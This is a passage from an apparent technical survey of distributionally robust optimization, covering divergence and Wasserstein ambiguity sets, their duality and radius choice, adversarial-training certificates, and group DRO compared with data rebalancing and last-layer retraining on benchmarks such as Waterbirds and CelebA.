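| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.267 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.52 | 6.5 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.9 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.14, 0.20, 0.56 | 7 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 7 |

The last two sets give the same mean with different weights. CVaR gives no weight to the three smallest losses, so a model trained on it learns from only 40% of the examples at any moment. The chi-squared ball gives every case some weight but puts more on the largest loss than CVaR does.

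### A penalty on the spread of losses

The worst-case means of 5 and 7 for the chi-squared balls follow a simple rule. The adversary raises the mean by $\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the original mean. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the losses, so

$$\max_{D_\phi\le r}\sum_i p_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

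provided that the weights that achieve equality are not negative. In the example this holds up to a radius of 10/9. Beyond it, the formula would require a negative weight on the loss of 1, and it overstates the worst case.

Other smooth divergences behave almost the same way when the radius is small. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, the worst-case mean equals the formula above plus an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt r$, provided $\phi$ is scaled to have the same curvature at 1 as the chi-squared function. The Kullback-Leibler function has half that curvature, so its penalty is $\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. For a radius of 0.05, this approximation gives a worst-case mean of 5, compared with the exact value of 5.05.

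Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, used this connection to improve learning from limited data. A decision may have a low average loss on the records by luck, especially when its losses vary widely. Minimizing the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation would account for this, but that objective is generally not convex, even when the loss is, and it can rise when a loss that was already low falls further. The worst-case mean over a chi-squared ball has neither defect. They showed that the two objectives agree with high probability when the ball's radius is proportional to $1/n$ and the variance is not too small.

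### Choosing the radius

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish two ways to justify a radius. The stricter one makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. If the loss can take only $m$ values, $n$ times the chi-squared divergence of the true distribution from the data approximately follows a standard chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With 1,000 records, 200 for each of the five losses, the radius for 95% confidence is $9.49/1000$, or about 0.0095, and the worst-case mean is 4.31. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case mean is at least the true expected loss for every decision, including one chosen using the same records.

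The other justification requires only that the worst-case mean exceed the true expected loss, so a smaller ball is enough. A radius of $2.71/n$ gives a penalty of 1.645 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt n$. This yields the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit for a mean, which is 4.16 in the example. The guarantee is weaker because it applies only to a decision fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues note that extending it to a decision chosen from the data typically requires limits on how complex the loss functions can be.

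A radius proportional to $1/n$ makes the penalty shrink at the same rate as the sampling error. With a fixed radius $r$, the true expected loss of a decision exceeds the bound much less often, but the penalty remains however much data arrive. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its two arguments exchanged, Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that the probability of exceeding the bound falls roughly as $e^{-rn}$.

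All these guarantees assume that the records come from the distribution in which the decision will be used, so they do not cover distribution shift. A radius that shrinks with $n$ offers less protection against shift as the data grow, so the radius has to be chosen on another basis. For CVaR, a natural basis is the size of the smallest subgroup to be protected. In the example, any subgroup that makes up at least 40% of the cases has an average loss of at most 7, because restricting the data to that subgroup multiplies no weight by more than 2.5. This holds even if nobody has identified the subgroup or recorded who belongs to it.

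### Outcomes absent from the data

If the ball uses the Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared divergence, no radius can raise the worst-case mean in the example above 10, because both divergences are infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome absent from the data. When outcomes are continuous, the true distribution gives zero probability to each recorded value, so it lies outside every such ball. Penalizing the standard deviation can still produce a valid bound on the mean, even though the ball excludes the distribution that the decision will face. Liu and colleagues also construct a continuous loss function for which a Kullback-Leibler ball no longer gives a guarantee that holds for all decisions at once.

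Some divergences do allow new outcomes. One is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary can take the weight of 0.2 from the loss of 1 and place it on the largest possible loss. The mean then rises to 5.8 if only recorded losses are possible, and to 23.8 if a loss of 100 is possible. Moving weight to a new outcome uses the same amount of the radius whether that outcome is a slightly darker copy of a recorded scan or random noise. Sets based on optimal transport also take into account how far the weight moves, and Liu and colleagues restore the lost guarantee by combining a transport distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

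### Outliers

The adversary raises the weight of a large loss whether it comes from a rare but important case or from a mistake in the data. Suppose the last loss in the example should have been 10 but someone recorded it as 100. The mean rises from 4 to 22, and the average of the worst 40% rises from 7 to 52.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that training with CVaR and chi-squared balls performed poorly and unstably on large real datasets, which they attributed partly to outliers. Training became more stable when they removed suspected outliers from a dataset of criminal records, and became unstable again when they flipped some labels at random. Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), assumes that up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data may be corrupt. In each batch of training examples, it discards the fraction $\epsilon$ with the largest losses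 and computes the worst-case mean of the rest. With $\epsilon=0.2$, it drops the last case in the example, and the average of the worst 40% of the remaining four is 3.6, whether the dropped loss was 10 or 100.

This improved both accuracy and stability in experiments, but the rule does not distinguish mislabelled examples from correct ones with high loss. If the loss of 10 comes from a real patient with a rare condition, DORO excludes a patient the worst-case objective was meant to protect. The fraction $\epsilon$ therefore has to be larger than the share of errors and smaller than the share of any group that matters.

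Noise can also distort the weights when every example is sound. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small language model on its own answers, scored by three teacher models, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. A standard robust method raised the share of training for whichever subject had the largest estimated loss. The apparent worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps. On 54% of the steps without a spike, its estimated loss exceeded the next largest by less than one standard deviation of the noise. A brief spike in the code signal, to about 30 times its usual level, raised code's share from 0.30 to 0.56, and the share stayed there after code was no longer the worst subject.

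The method kept the high share because each update started from the previous weights. Chen and colleagues instead recompute the starting weights at every update and clip each new loss to a range around its recent median. Clipping limits the influence of a spike without discarding it, so a lasting rise in the loss still changes the weights once the median has risen too. They also change the weights less when the differences are within the noise, and measure each subject against its own best level so far. The resulting model ranked first on most of the six benchmarks.

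### Classification error

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, which corresponds to a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that $\phi$-divergence balls achieve little for this loss. Since the loss takes only two values, the adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate $e$. It is $e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$ for a chi-squared ball and $e/\alpha$ for CVaR, each capped at 1. Both increase with $e$ up to that cap, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate. The only exception is a ball so large that even the best classifier has a worst-case rate of 1, since all classifiers then have the same worst-case rate.

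In practice, training minimizes a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate. Hu and colleagues showed that, under two further conditions, the robust classifier still makes the same predictions as the best ordinary one. The surrogate must be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing it without restrictions yields the most probable label for each input, as minimizing the common logistic loss does. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the best classifier.

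To see why, suppose the robustly trained model prefers label A to label B for some input. Examples of this input with label A have a lower loss than those with label B, so the adversary multiplies their weight by the same factor or a smaller one. If A is still more common than B after this reweighting, A must also have been more common in the original data. The argument holds for any input to which the adversary gives nonzero weight.

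This result may not hold for a model with limited flexibility, because such a model has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and changing the weights may change which trade minimizes the surrogate loss. But the worst-case error rate remains a poor guide. Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of cases, spread evenly over the population, and another errs on 9%, which are all the members of one minority. With a chi-squared radius of 0.5, their worst-case error rates are 31% and 29%, so the objective favours the second classifier, even though it fails the whole minority. Hu and colleagues proposed restricting the adversary to changing the weights of whole groups. If the minority is one of those groups, its error rate is 10% under the first classifier and 100% under the second, so the objective favours the first when the adversary can put all the weight on that group.

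## Ambiguity sets from the Wasserstein distance

Unlike a divergence, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart outcomes are. It measures the least movement of probability mass, weighted by distance, needed to turn one distribution into another.

### Moving probability mass

Suppose a company has recorded five delivery delays of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours, each with a weight of 0.2. Changing the last delay to 15 hours moves a weight of 0.2 by 5 hours, so the new distribution is at a Wasserstein distance of $0.2\times5=1$ from the data. Adding one hour to every delay also gives a distribution at a distance of 1.

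In general, a transport plan $\pi$ from $P$ to $Q$ is a joint distribution of a starting point $Z$, distributed as $P$, and an end point $Z'$, distributed as $Q$. If $d$ is the ground distance between two outcomes, the Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$ is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance of order one between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the empirical distribution contains every distribution within distance $r$ of it, including continuous distributions and ones with outcomes absent from the data.

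Suppose the goods spoil if the delay reaches 12 hours. No recorded delay is that long, so every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball gives spoilage a probability of zero. In a Wasserstein ball of order one and radius 1, the adversary can move the weight of 0.2 on the 10-hour delay to 12 hours, which uses $0.2\times2=0.4$ of the radius. The next nearest delay, 4 hours, is 8 hours short, so the remaining 0.6 is enough to move a weight of $0.6/8=0.075$ from there to 12 hours. The worst-case probability of spoilage is therefore 27.5%.

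### A price per unit of distance

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but duality again removes the adversary. Charge a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of distance that the mass travels. Any plan within the budget pays at most $\lambda r$, and no record $z_i$ can do better than its own best move, so the expected loss is at most $\lambda r$ plus the average of the best net gains. The strong duality theorem adds that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case:

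$$\sup_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat P$ is the distribution of the data. For order $p$, $r^p$ and $d^p$ replace $r$ and $d$.

In words, the adversary moves each record to the point that maximizes its loss minus the penalty for the move. The best penalty in the example is 1/8 per unit of delay. Moving the delay of 10 then gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 1/4. Moving the delay of 4 gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, so the adversary is indifferent and moves only part of that record's probability. The other records stay where they are. The formula gives $\frac18+\frac15\times\frac34=0.275$, as before.

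*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) proved this for order one and losses that are the maximum of several concave functions. It also turned the problem into a finite convex program, whereas earlier methods used global optimization and could miss the worst case. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) extended the theorem to balls around any distribution and to very general transport costs. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) covered every finite order. It also showed that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most $n+1$ points. In that distribution, at most one record splits in two, as the delay of 4 does in the example, and every other record moves as a whole.

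These general theorems require the loss to take the higher value wherever it jumps. Without this condition, the worst-case loss over a small ball may be very different from the loss on the data. If goods spoiled at any delay above 10 hours, but not at exactly 10, the adversary could spoil the last delivery with an arbitrarily small move. The worst-case chance of spoilage would then be at least 20% for every positive radius, even though no recorded delivery spoiled.

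### Regularizers as robust problems

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a loss is the smallest number for which moving an outcome by a distance $d$ never changes the loss by more than $Ld$. If the price $\lambda$ is at least $L$, no move is worth its cost and every record stays where it is. Setting $\lambda=L$ in the dual therefore gives

$$\sup_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+rL.$$

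The two sides are equal if the loss is convex and the outcomes can lie anywhere in an unbounded space. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so in some direction the loss eventually rises at a rate arbitrarily close to $L$. If the penalty per unit distance were below $L$, the adversary could gain without limit by moving a record farther in that direction, so the best penalty is exactly $L$.

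The worst case depends on whether the delays are bounded. Suppose the loss is the number of hours by which a delay exceeds 9. Its average over the five records is 0.2 and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so with unbounded delays and a radius of 1, the worst case is 1.2. The adversary can reach it by moving the delay of 10 to 15. If no delay can exceed 12 hours, the adversary has to use part of the budget to move the delay of 4, which gains less per hour, and the worst case is 0.825.

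For linear regression, the formula produces a familiar method. The model predicts an outcome $y$ from features $x$ as $w^\top x$, with loss $|w^\top x-y|$. Let the adversary change the features but not the outcome. Moving $x$ by $\delta$ changes the loss by at most $|w^\top\delta|\le\lVert w\rVert_*\lVert\delta\rVert$, where the dual norm $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the largest value of $w^\top\delta$ over moves of length 1. Some move attains this value, so $L=\lVert w\rVert_*$ and the robust problem is

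$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|w^\top x_i-y_i|+r\lVert w\rVert_*.$$

Statisticians have long added such penalties, called regularizers, to keep a model from fitting the noise in a small dataset. Here the radius sets the strength of the penalty, and the ground distance sets its form. If the length of a move is the largest change in any one feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a method that tends to set many weights to zero. If the length is Euclidean, the penalty is the Euclidean length of $w$. For $w=(3,-4)$ and a radius of 0.1, the two penalties are 0.7 and 0.5.

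Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved the equivalence for linear regression with any convex Lipschitz loss. They call it counterintuitive to keep the outcomes fixed, because this assumes that every future outcome already appears in the training data. If the adversary can also change $y$, the penalty becomes $\lVert(w,-1)\rVert_*$. The worst-case distributions are also strange. With 100 records and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a thousandth of one record's weight by a distance of 10,000. For the absolute loss, shifting every record by 0.1 raises the average loss by exactly the same amount.

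Squared loss has no Lipschitz constant, and its worst case over an order-one ball is infinite. Moving a weight of $r/t$ by a distance $t$ stays within a ball of radius $r$ but adds about $rt$ to the expected squared loss, and this increase grows without limit as $t$ does. An order-two ball prevents this by limiting the mean squared distance moved. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the adversary can then raise the regression's root-mean-square error by at most $r\lVert w\rVert_*$. Moving each record in proportion to its error attains this bound.

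### Pointwise perturbations

The higher the order, the more a long move costs compared with several short ones. In the limit, $W_\infty$ is the largest distance that any mass travels under the best plan. A distribution lies in the infinity-order ball of radius $r$ exactly when some plan moves no mass further than $r$. The records therefore no longer share a budget, and the adversary can choose the worst point near each one separately:

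$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{d(z,z_i)\le r}\ell(z).$$

If the adversary can change inputs but not labels, this is the objective of adversarial training, which approximates the inner maximum with a few gradient steps on each input. The table compares the orders for the five delays and a radius of 1.

| Order | What is at most 1 hour | Worst mean delay (recorded: 4) | Worst mean squared delay (recorded: 26) | Worst chance of spoilage (recorded: 0%) |
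|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average move | 5 | Infinite | 27.5% |
| 2 | Root-mean-square move | 5 | 37.2 | 20.3% |
| $\infty$ | Largest move | 5 | 35 | 0% |

Dividing the budget unevenly gives the adversary no advantage when the loss is linear, but it matters with the spoilage loss. A one-hour shift spoils nothing, but lower orders let the adversary shift records far from the threshold less and the one close to it more. For a given radius, each ball contains the balls of higher order, so a guarantee for order one or two also covers pointwise perturbations. The drawback is that it also protects against uneven shifts that may never occur. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) recommends infinity-order balls for measurement errors with a known limit and order-two balls for samples from a shifted population.

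### A certificate for neural networks

For a neural network, even finding the worst point near a single input can be NP-hard. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this by fixing the price instead of the radius. For model parameters $\theta$ and squared Euclidean distance, they replace the loss on each example $z_i$ with

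$$\phi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)=\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2\big].$$

Subtracting a large enough multiple of the squared distance from the original example makes the objective concave in $z$, even if the loss is not. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L'$ per unit of distance, any penalty coefficient above $L'/2$ is enough. Gradient ascent then finds the unique maximum quickly. Each training step draws an example, moves it by gradient ascent and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss at the new point. Sinha and colleagues proved that this method approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, and found that it took 5 to 10 times as long.

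Duality also provides the certificate. Let $P_0$ be the distribution that produced the $n$ training examples. With high probability, for every $\theta$ and every budget $\rho$ of mean squared distance,

$$\sup_{W_2(P,P_0)^2\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n.$$

The error term $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the model. Apart from this term, the bound is tightest when $\rho$ equals the mean squared distance that the training examples moved. Users therefore choose the penalty on distance first and find out afterwards how large a shift they have protected against.

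The certificate limits the average loss and can therefore limit the error rate, but it does not guarantee the correct answer on any particular input. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and it is at least $\log2\approx0.69$ for every wrong answer. A certified average loss of 0.069 would therefore mean an error rate of at most 10%.

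The bound is also valid only if the computed $\phi_\lambda$ is the maximum. This requires a smooth network and a large penalty $\lambda$, which makes $\lambda\rho$ large unless the shift is small. In their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the inner problem was concave at 98% of the training examples. All models reached at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed test images. The new method resisted small attacks better than three other forms of adversarial training, but did worse against large ones.

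Sinha and colleagues concede that $\epsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate. The term isn't needed to bound a given model's average loss on perturbed versions of a particular test set, because duality applies directly to the test examples. The resulting bound holds for every pointwise perturbation with squared length at most $\rho$, but it gives no guarantee for new examples.

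### How large the ball must be

As with divergence balls, one way to obtain a guarantee for new examples is to choose a radius that covers the true distribution. If this distribution has light tails and the outcome has $m$ dimensions (other than two, a case with a slightly different formula), the radius that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive for confidence $1-\beta$ and a large sample is

$$r_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

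where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails.

Because of the exponent, shrinking the radius while keeping the guarantee takes far more data in high dimensions. Halving the radius takes four times as much data in one dimension, 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions, and about $10^{236}$ times as much for images with 784 pixels. According to the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), no better rate is possible in general if the ambiguity set must contain the true distribution.

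Here too, a smaller ball can be enough. In the regression example, the worst case adds a penalty of $r\lVert w\rVert_*$. For bounded features and Euclidean distance, the typical gap between a model's loss on the data and its true expected loss is of order $\lVert w\rVert_*/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of features. A radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ can therefore cover the gap, even though the ball almost certainly excludes the true distribution. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for models with bounded weights, and *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gave the first such guarantee for general losses at finite sample sizes.

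These smaller radii depend on the decision problem. A company that uses the same delivery records to set prices, staffing and stock may still want one ball that contains the true distribution. Even then, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their formula in practice, because its constants make the radius too large. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests several values on data withheld from the optimization.

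Because Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, a modeler can account for later distribution shift by adding a bound on that shift to the radius. If the ball needs a radius of 0.3 to cover the sampling error and the later shift is at most 0.5, a radius of 0.8 covers both.

### Which shifts each ball contains

Gao and Kleywegt give an example in which a Kullback-Leibler ball protects against the wrong shift. A poor camera takes a photograph with too little contrast, making dark pixels too light and light pixels too dark. The decision-maker sees only how often each of the 256 grey levels occurs in the photograph, and wants a ball around these frequencies that contains the true ones. Gao and Kleywegt compare the true image with one so dark that few details are visible.

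| Distance from the recorded image | True image | Very dark image |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein distance, in grey levels | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any Kullback-Leibler ball that includes the true image also includes the dark one, while a Wasserstein ball of radius 31 includes only the true one. The divergence does not reflect that the camera changed each pixel by only a moderate number of levels.

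The advantage reverses when the proportions of known cases change. Suppose patients with a certain condition make up 1% of a hospital's records but 20% of its future patients. No record's weight rises by more than a factor of 20, so the ambiguity set for CVaR over the worst 5% contains this shift. For an order-one Wasserstein ball to contain it, the radius must be large enough to move 19% of the mass from one group to the other. If all patients within a group are alike and the groups are a distance $D$ apart, the radius must be at least $0.19D$. A ball of that size also allows the adversary to alter every patient's record by $0.19D$, which could be far more than any realistic measurement error.

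### Distances, large radii and neural networks

How meaningful a Wasserstein ball is depends on its ground distance. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of pixel values, though a viewer would hardly notice, while changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8. In text, inserting the word "not" may reverse the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word. Distances between a trained model's internal representations can reflect meaning better, but then the guarantee depends on how good that model is.

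A radius can be too large even when the distance is sensible. If an example of one class lies at a distance of 1 from an example of another, an infinity-order ball of radius 0.5 lets the adversary move both to the midpoint while keeping their labels. A classifier that gives one answer per input must then get at least one of them wrong. With lower orders, the adversary can also concentrate probability mass in implausible places. Esteban-Pérez and Morales (2019), in *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints*, note that the worst-case distribution may put all its mass on a single point. They exclude some of these distributions by using prior knowledge about which regions are more likely than others.

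*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) instead divides the outcomes into regions and gives each its own transport budget, so the dual has a separate multiplier for each region. For example, the delivery company could split its budget of 1 in proportion to the number of records, with 0.8 for delays below 5 hours and 0.2 for longer ones. The adversary can then move only half of the weight at 10 hours to the threshold, and the worst-case chance of spoilage falls from 27.5% to 20%. Papagoudis and Boskos set the budgets by simulation and leave finite-sample guarantees to later work.

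A second source of data can also shrink the set. Suppose one sample has a mean delay of 4 hours and the true distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of 3 of it, while another sample has a mean of 8 hours and the true distribution is within 2 of it. Two distributions' means cannot differ by more than the distance between them, so the true mean lies between 6 and 7 hours, whereas the second sample alone would allow a mean as high as 10. Şen and colleagues optimize over such intersections of Wasserstein balls. Even deciding whether several order-two balls have any distribution in common is NP-hard, and for three samples of 1,000 records each, known exact methods must consider a billion combinations of records. Şen and colleagues therefore link the balls through multiplier functions and allow only affine ones, much as affine rules simplify adjustable decisions. This gives an upper bound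 on the worst-case loss, and the size of the problem grows only with the total number of records. In one experiment, the resulting classifier fell short of the best possible one by roughly half as much as a classifier trained on a single set.

Their method can also train neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters, but it then guarantees only an approximate stationary point. It still requires a tractable way to find the worst case over each ball, which is hard when the loss is an irregular function of the input. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the worst case. The Lipschitz bound is never lower than the worst case, but it can be very loose for a deep network. The usual estimate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, so if the constant for each of 10 layers is twice as large as necessary, the penalty is 1,024 times too large.

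## Training for the worst-off group

When a dataset is divided into named groups, the adversary only has to find the group with the highest average loss. This doesn't require defining a transport cost or a distance between examples.

### Mixtures of named groups

Suppose the training data come from $m$ groups, such as patients at different hospitals, and group $g$ has distribution $P_g$. The worst-group objective is

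$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Minimizing the worst-group loss is DRO with an ambiguity set containing every mixture $\sum_g q_gP_g$ of the group distributions $P_g$, where the weights $q_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group, because a weighted average of the group losses never exceeds the largest of them. If a model's worst-group loss is 0.3, its expected loss is at most 0.3 for any group shares. The guarantee does not cover changes within a group, such as a new scanner at one of the hospitals.

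Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this objective to large neural networks. They preferred groups to a divergence ball because a ball wide enough to cover large shifts also contains many implausible distributions. Their method requires a group label for every training example but does not use group labels at prediction time.

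### The group DRO algorithm

An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their own algorithm, group DRO, shifts weight gradually. It starts with $q_g=1/m$ for every group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
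3. Move the parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

For example, a clinic wants to set a single starting dose for three groups of patients, whose ideal doses are 1, 2 and 3 mg. The loss is the squared error. The groups make up 80%, 10% and 10% of patients, so the dose with the lowest average loss is 1.3 mg. The table shows two updates from that dose with $\eta_q=0.5$ and $\eta_\theta=0.2$. Each update uses all three groups at once, so the example involves no randomness.

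| | Group weights | Dose | Group losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.30 mg | 0.09, 0.49, 2.89 |
| After update 1 | 0.16, 0.19, 0.65 | 1.77 mg | 0.60, 0.05, 1.50 |
| After update 2 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.77 | 2.12 mg | 1.26, 0.02, 0.77 |

In the first update, the weights are proportional to $e^{0.045}$, $e^{0.245}$ and $e^{1.445}$. The weighted gradient is $-2.37$, which raises the dose by 0.47 mg. The second update overshoots 2 mg, the dose with the lowest worst-case loss, and group 1 becomes the worst-off. A third update would still give group 3 a weight of 0.77, because the weights depend on each group's total loss so far. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the average of the parameters over $T$ steps approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

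Fixed weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 would also have led to 2 mg. Such weights always exist when the loss is convex, but finding them means solving the robust problem first. When the loss is not convex, they may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

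Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. For Waterbirds, they pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. Each combination of label and irrelevant feature forms a group.

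The table gives accuracy on test images or sentences for the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0% (97.3%) | 41.1% (94.8%) | 65.7% (82.5%) |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% (97.4%) | 41.1% (94.7%) | 66.4% (82.0%) |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% (93.8%) | 25.0% (94.6%) | 66.0% (82.8%) |
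| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% (93.2%) | 88.3% (91.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two tasks. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, including those in the smallest groups, so the failures appeared only on new examples. Once the training loss is near zero on every example, it is near zero for every group, and there is nothing left to gain from minimizing the worst group's loss.

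Stopping training early prevents the network from memorizing the training data, so reducing errors in one group can increase them in another. Ordinary training then leaves small groups with high error rates, which group DRO reduces. A penalty on large parameters, up to 10,000 times the usual strength, had a similar effect on the image tasks. With this penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

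Overfitting was still worse for small groups. On Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA.

### Rebalancing and last-layer retraining

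A simpler remedy is to discard examples until all groups are the same size, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this remedy with group DRO on the same three tasks and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

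| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal group sizes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Discarding data worked about as well as group DRO on every task except MultiNLI, and was seven times faster. Ordinary training also did much better than in the earlier study, where it reached at most 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage on these two tasks may therefore have come from the choice of training settings. Choosing those settings depends on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy to choose them instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

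MultiNLI is different because the misleading words occur in only 7% of the training examples, so equalizing the group sizes discards most of the useful data to remove a minor bias. In tests by Sagawa and colleagues, keeping all the data and giving small groups more weight also did badly on MultiNLI, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. This weighting counts every group equally, however hard it is to learn, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights as the losses change.

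Another alternative is to retrain only the network's last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. They therefore retrained that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group, which takes minutes.

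*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the benefit to this balance. In experiments that varied the group proportions in both training stages, retraining the last layer generally helped only if the held-out set was better balanced than the original training data. Perfect balance was not always best, and on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

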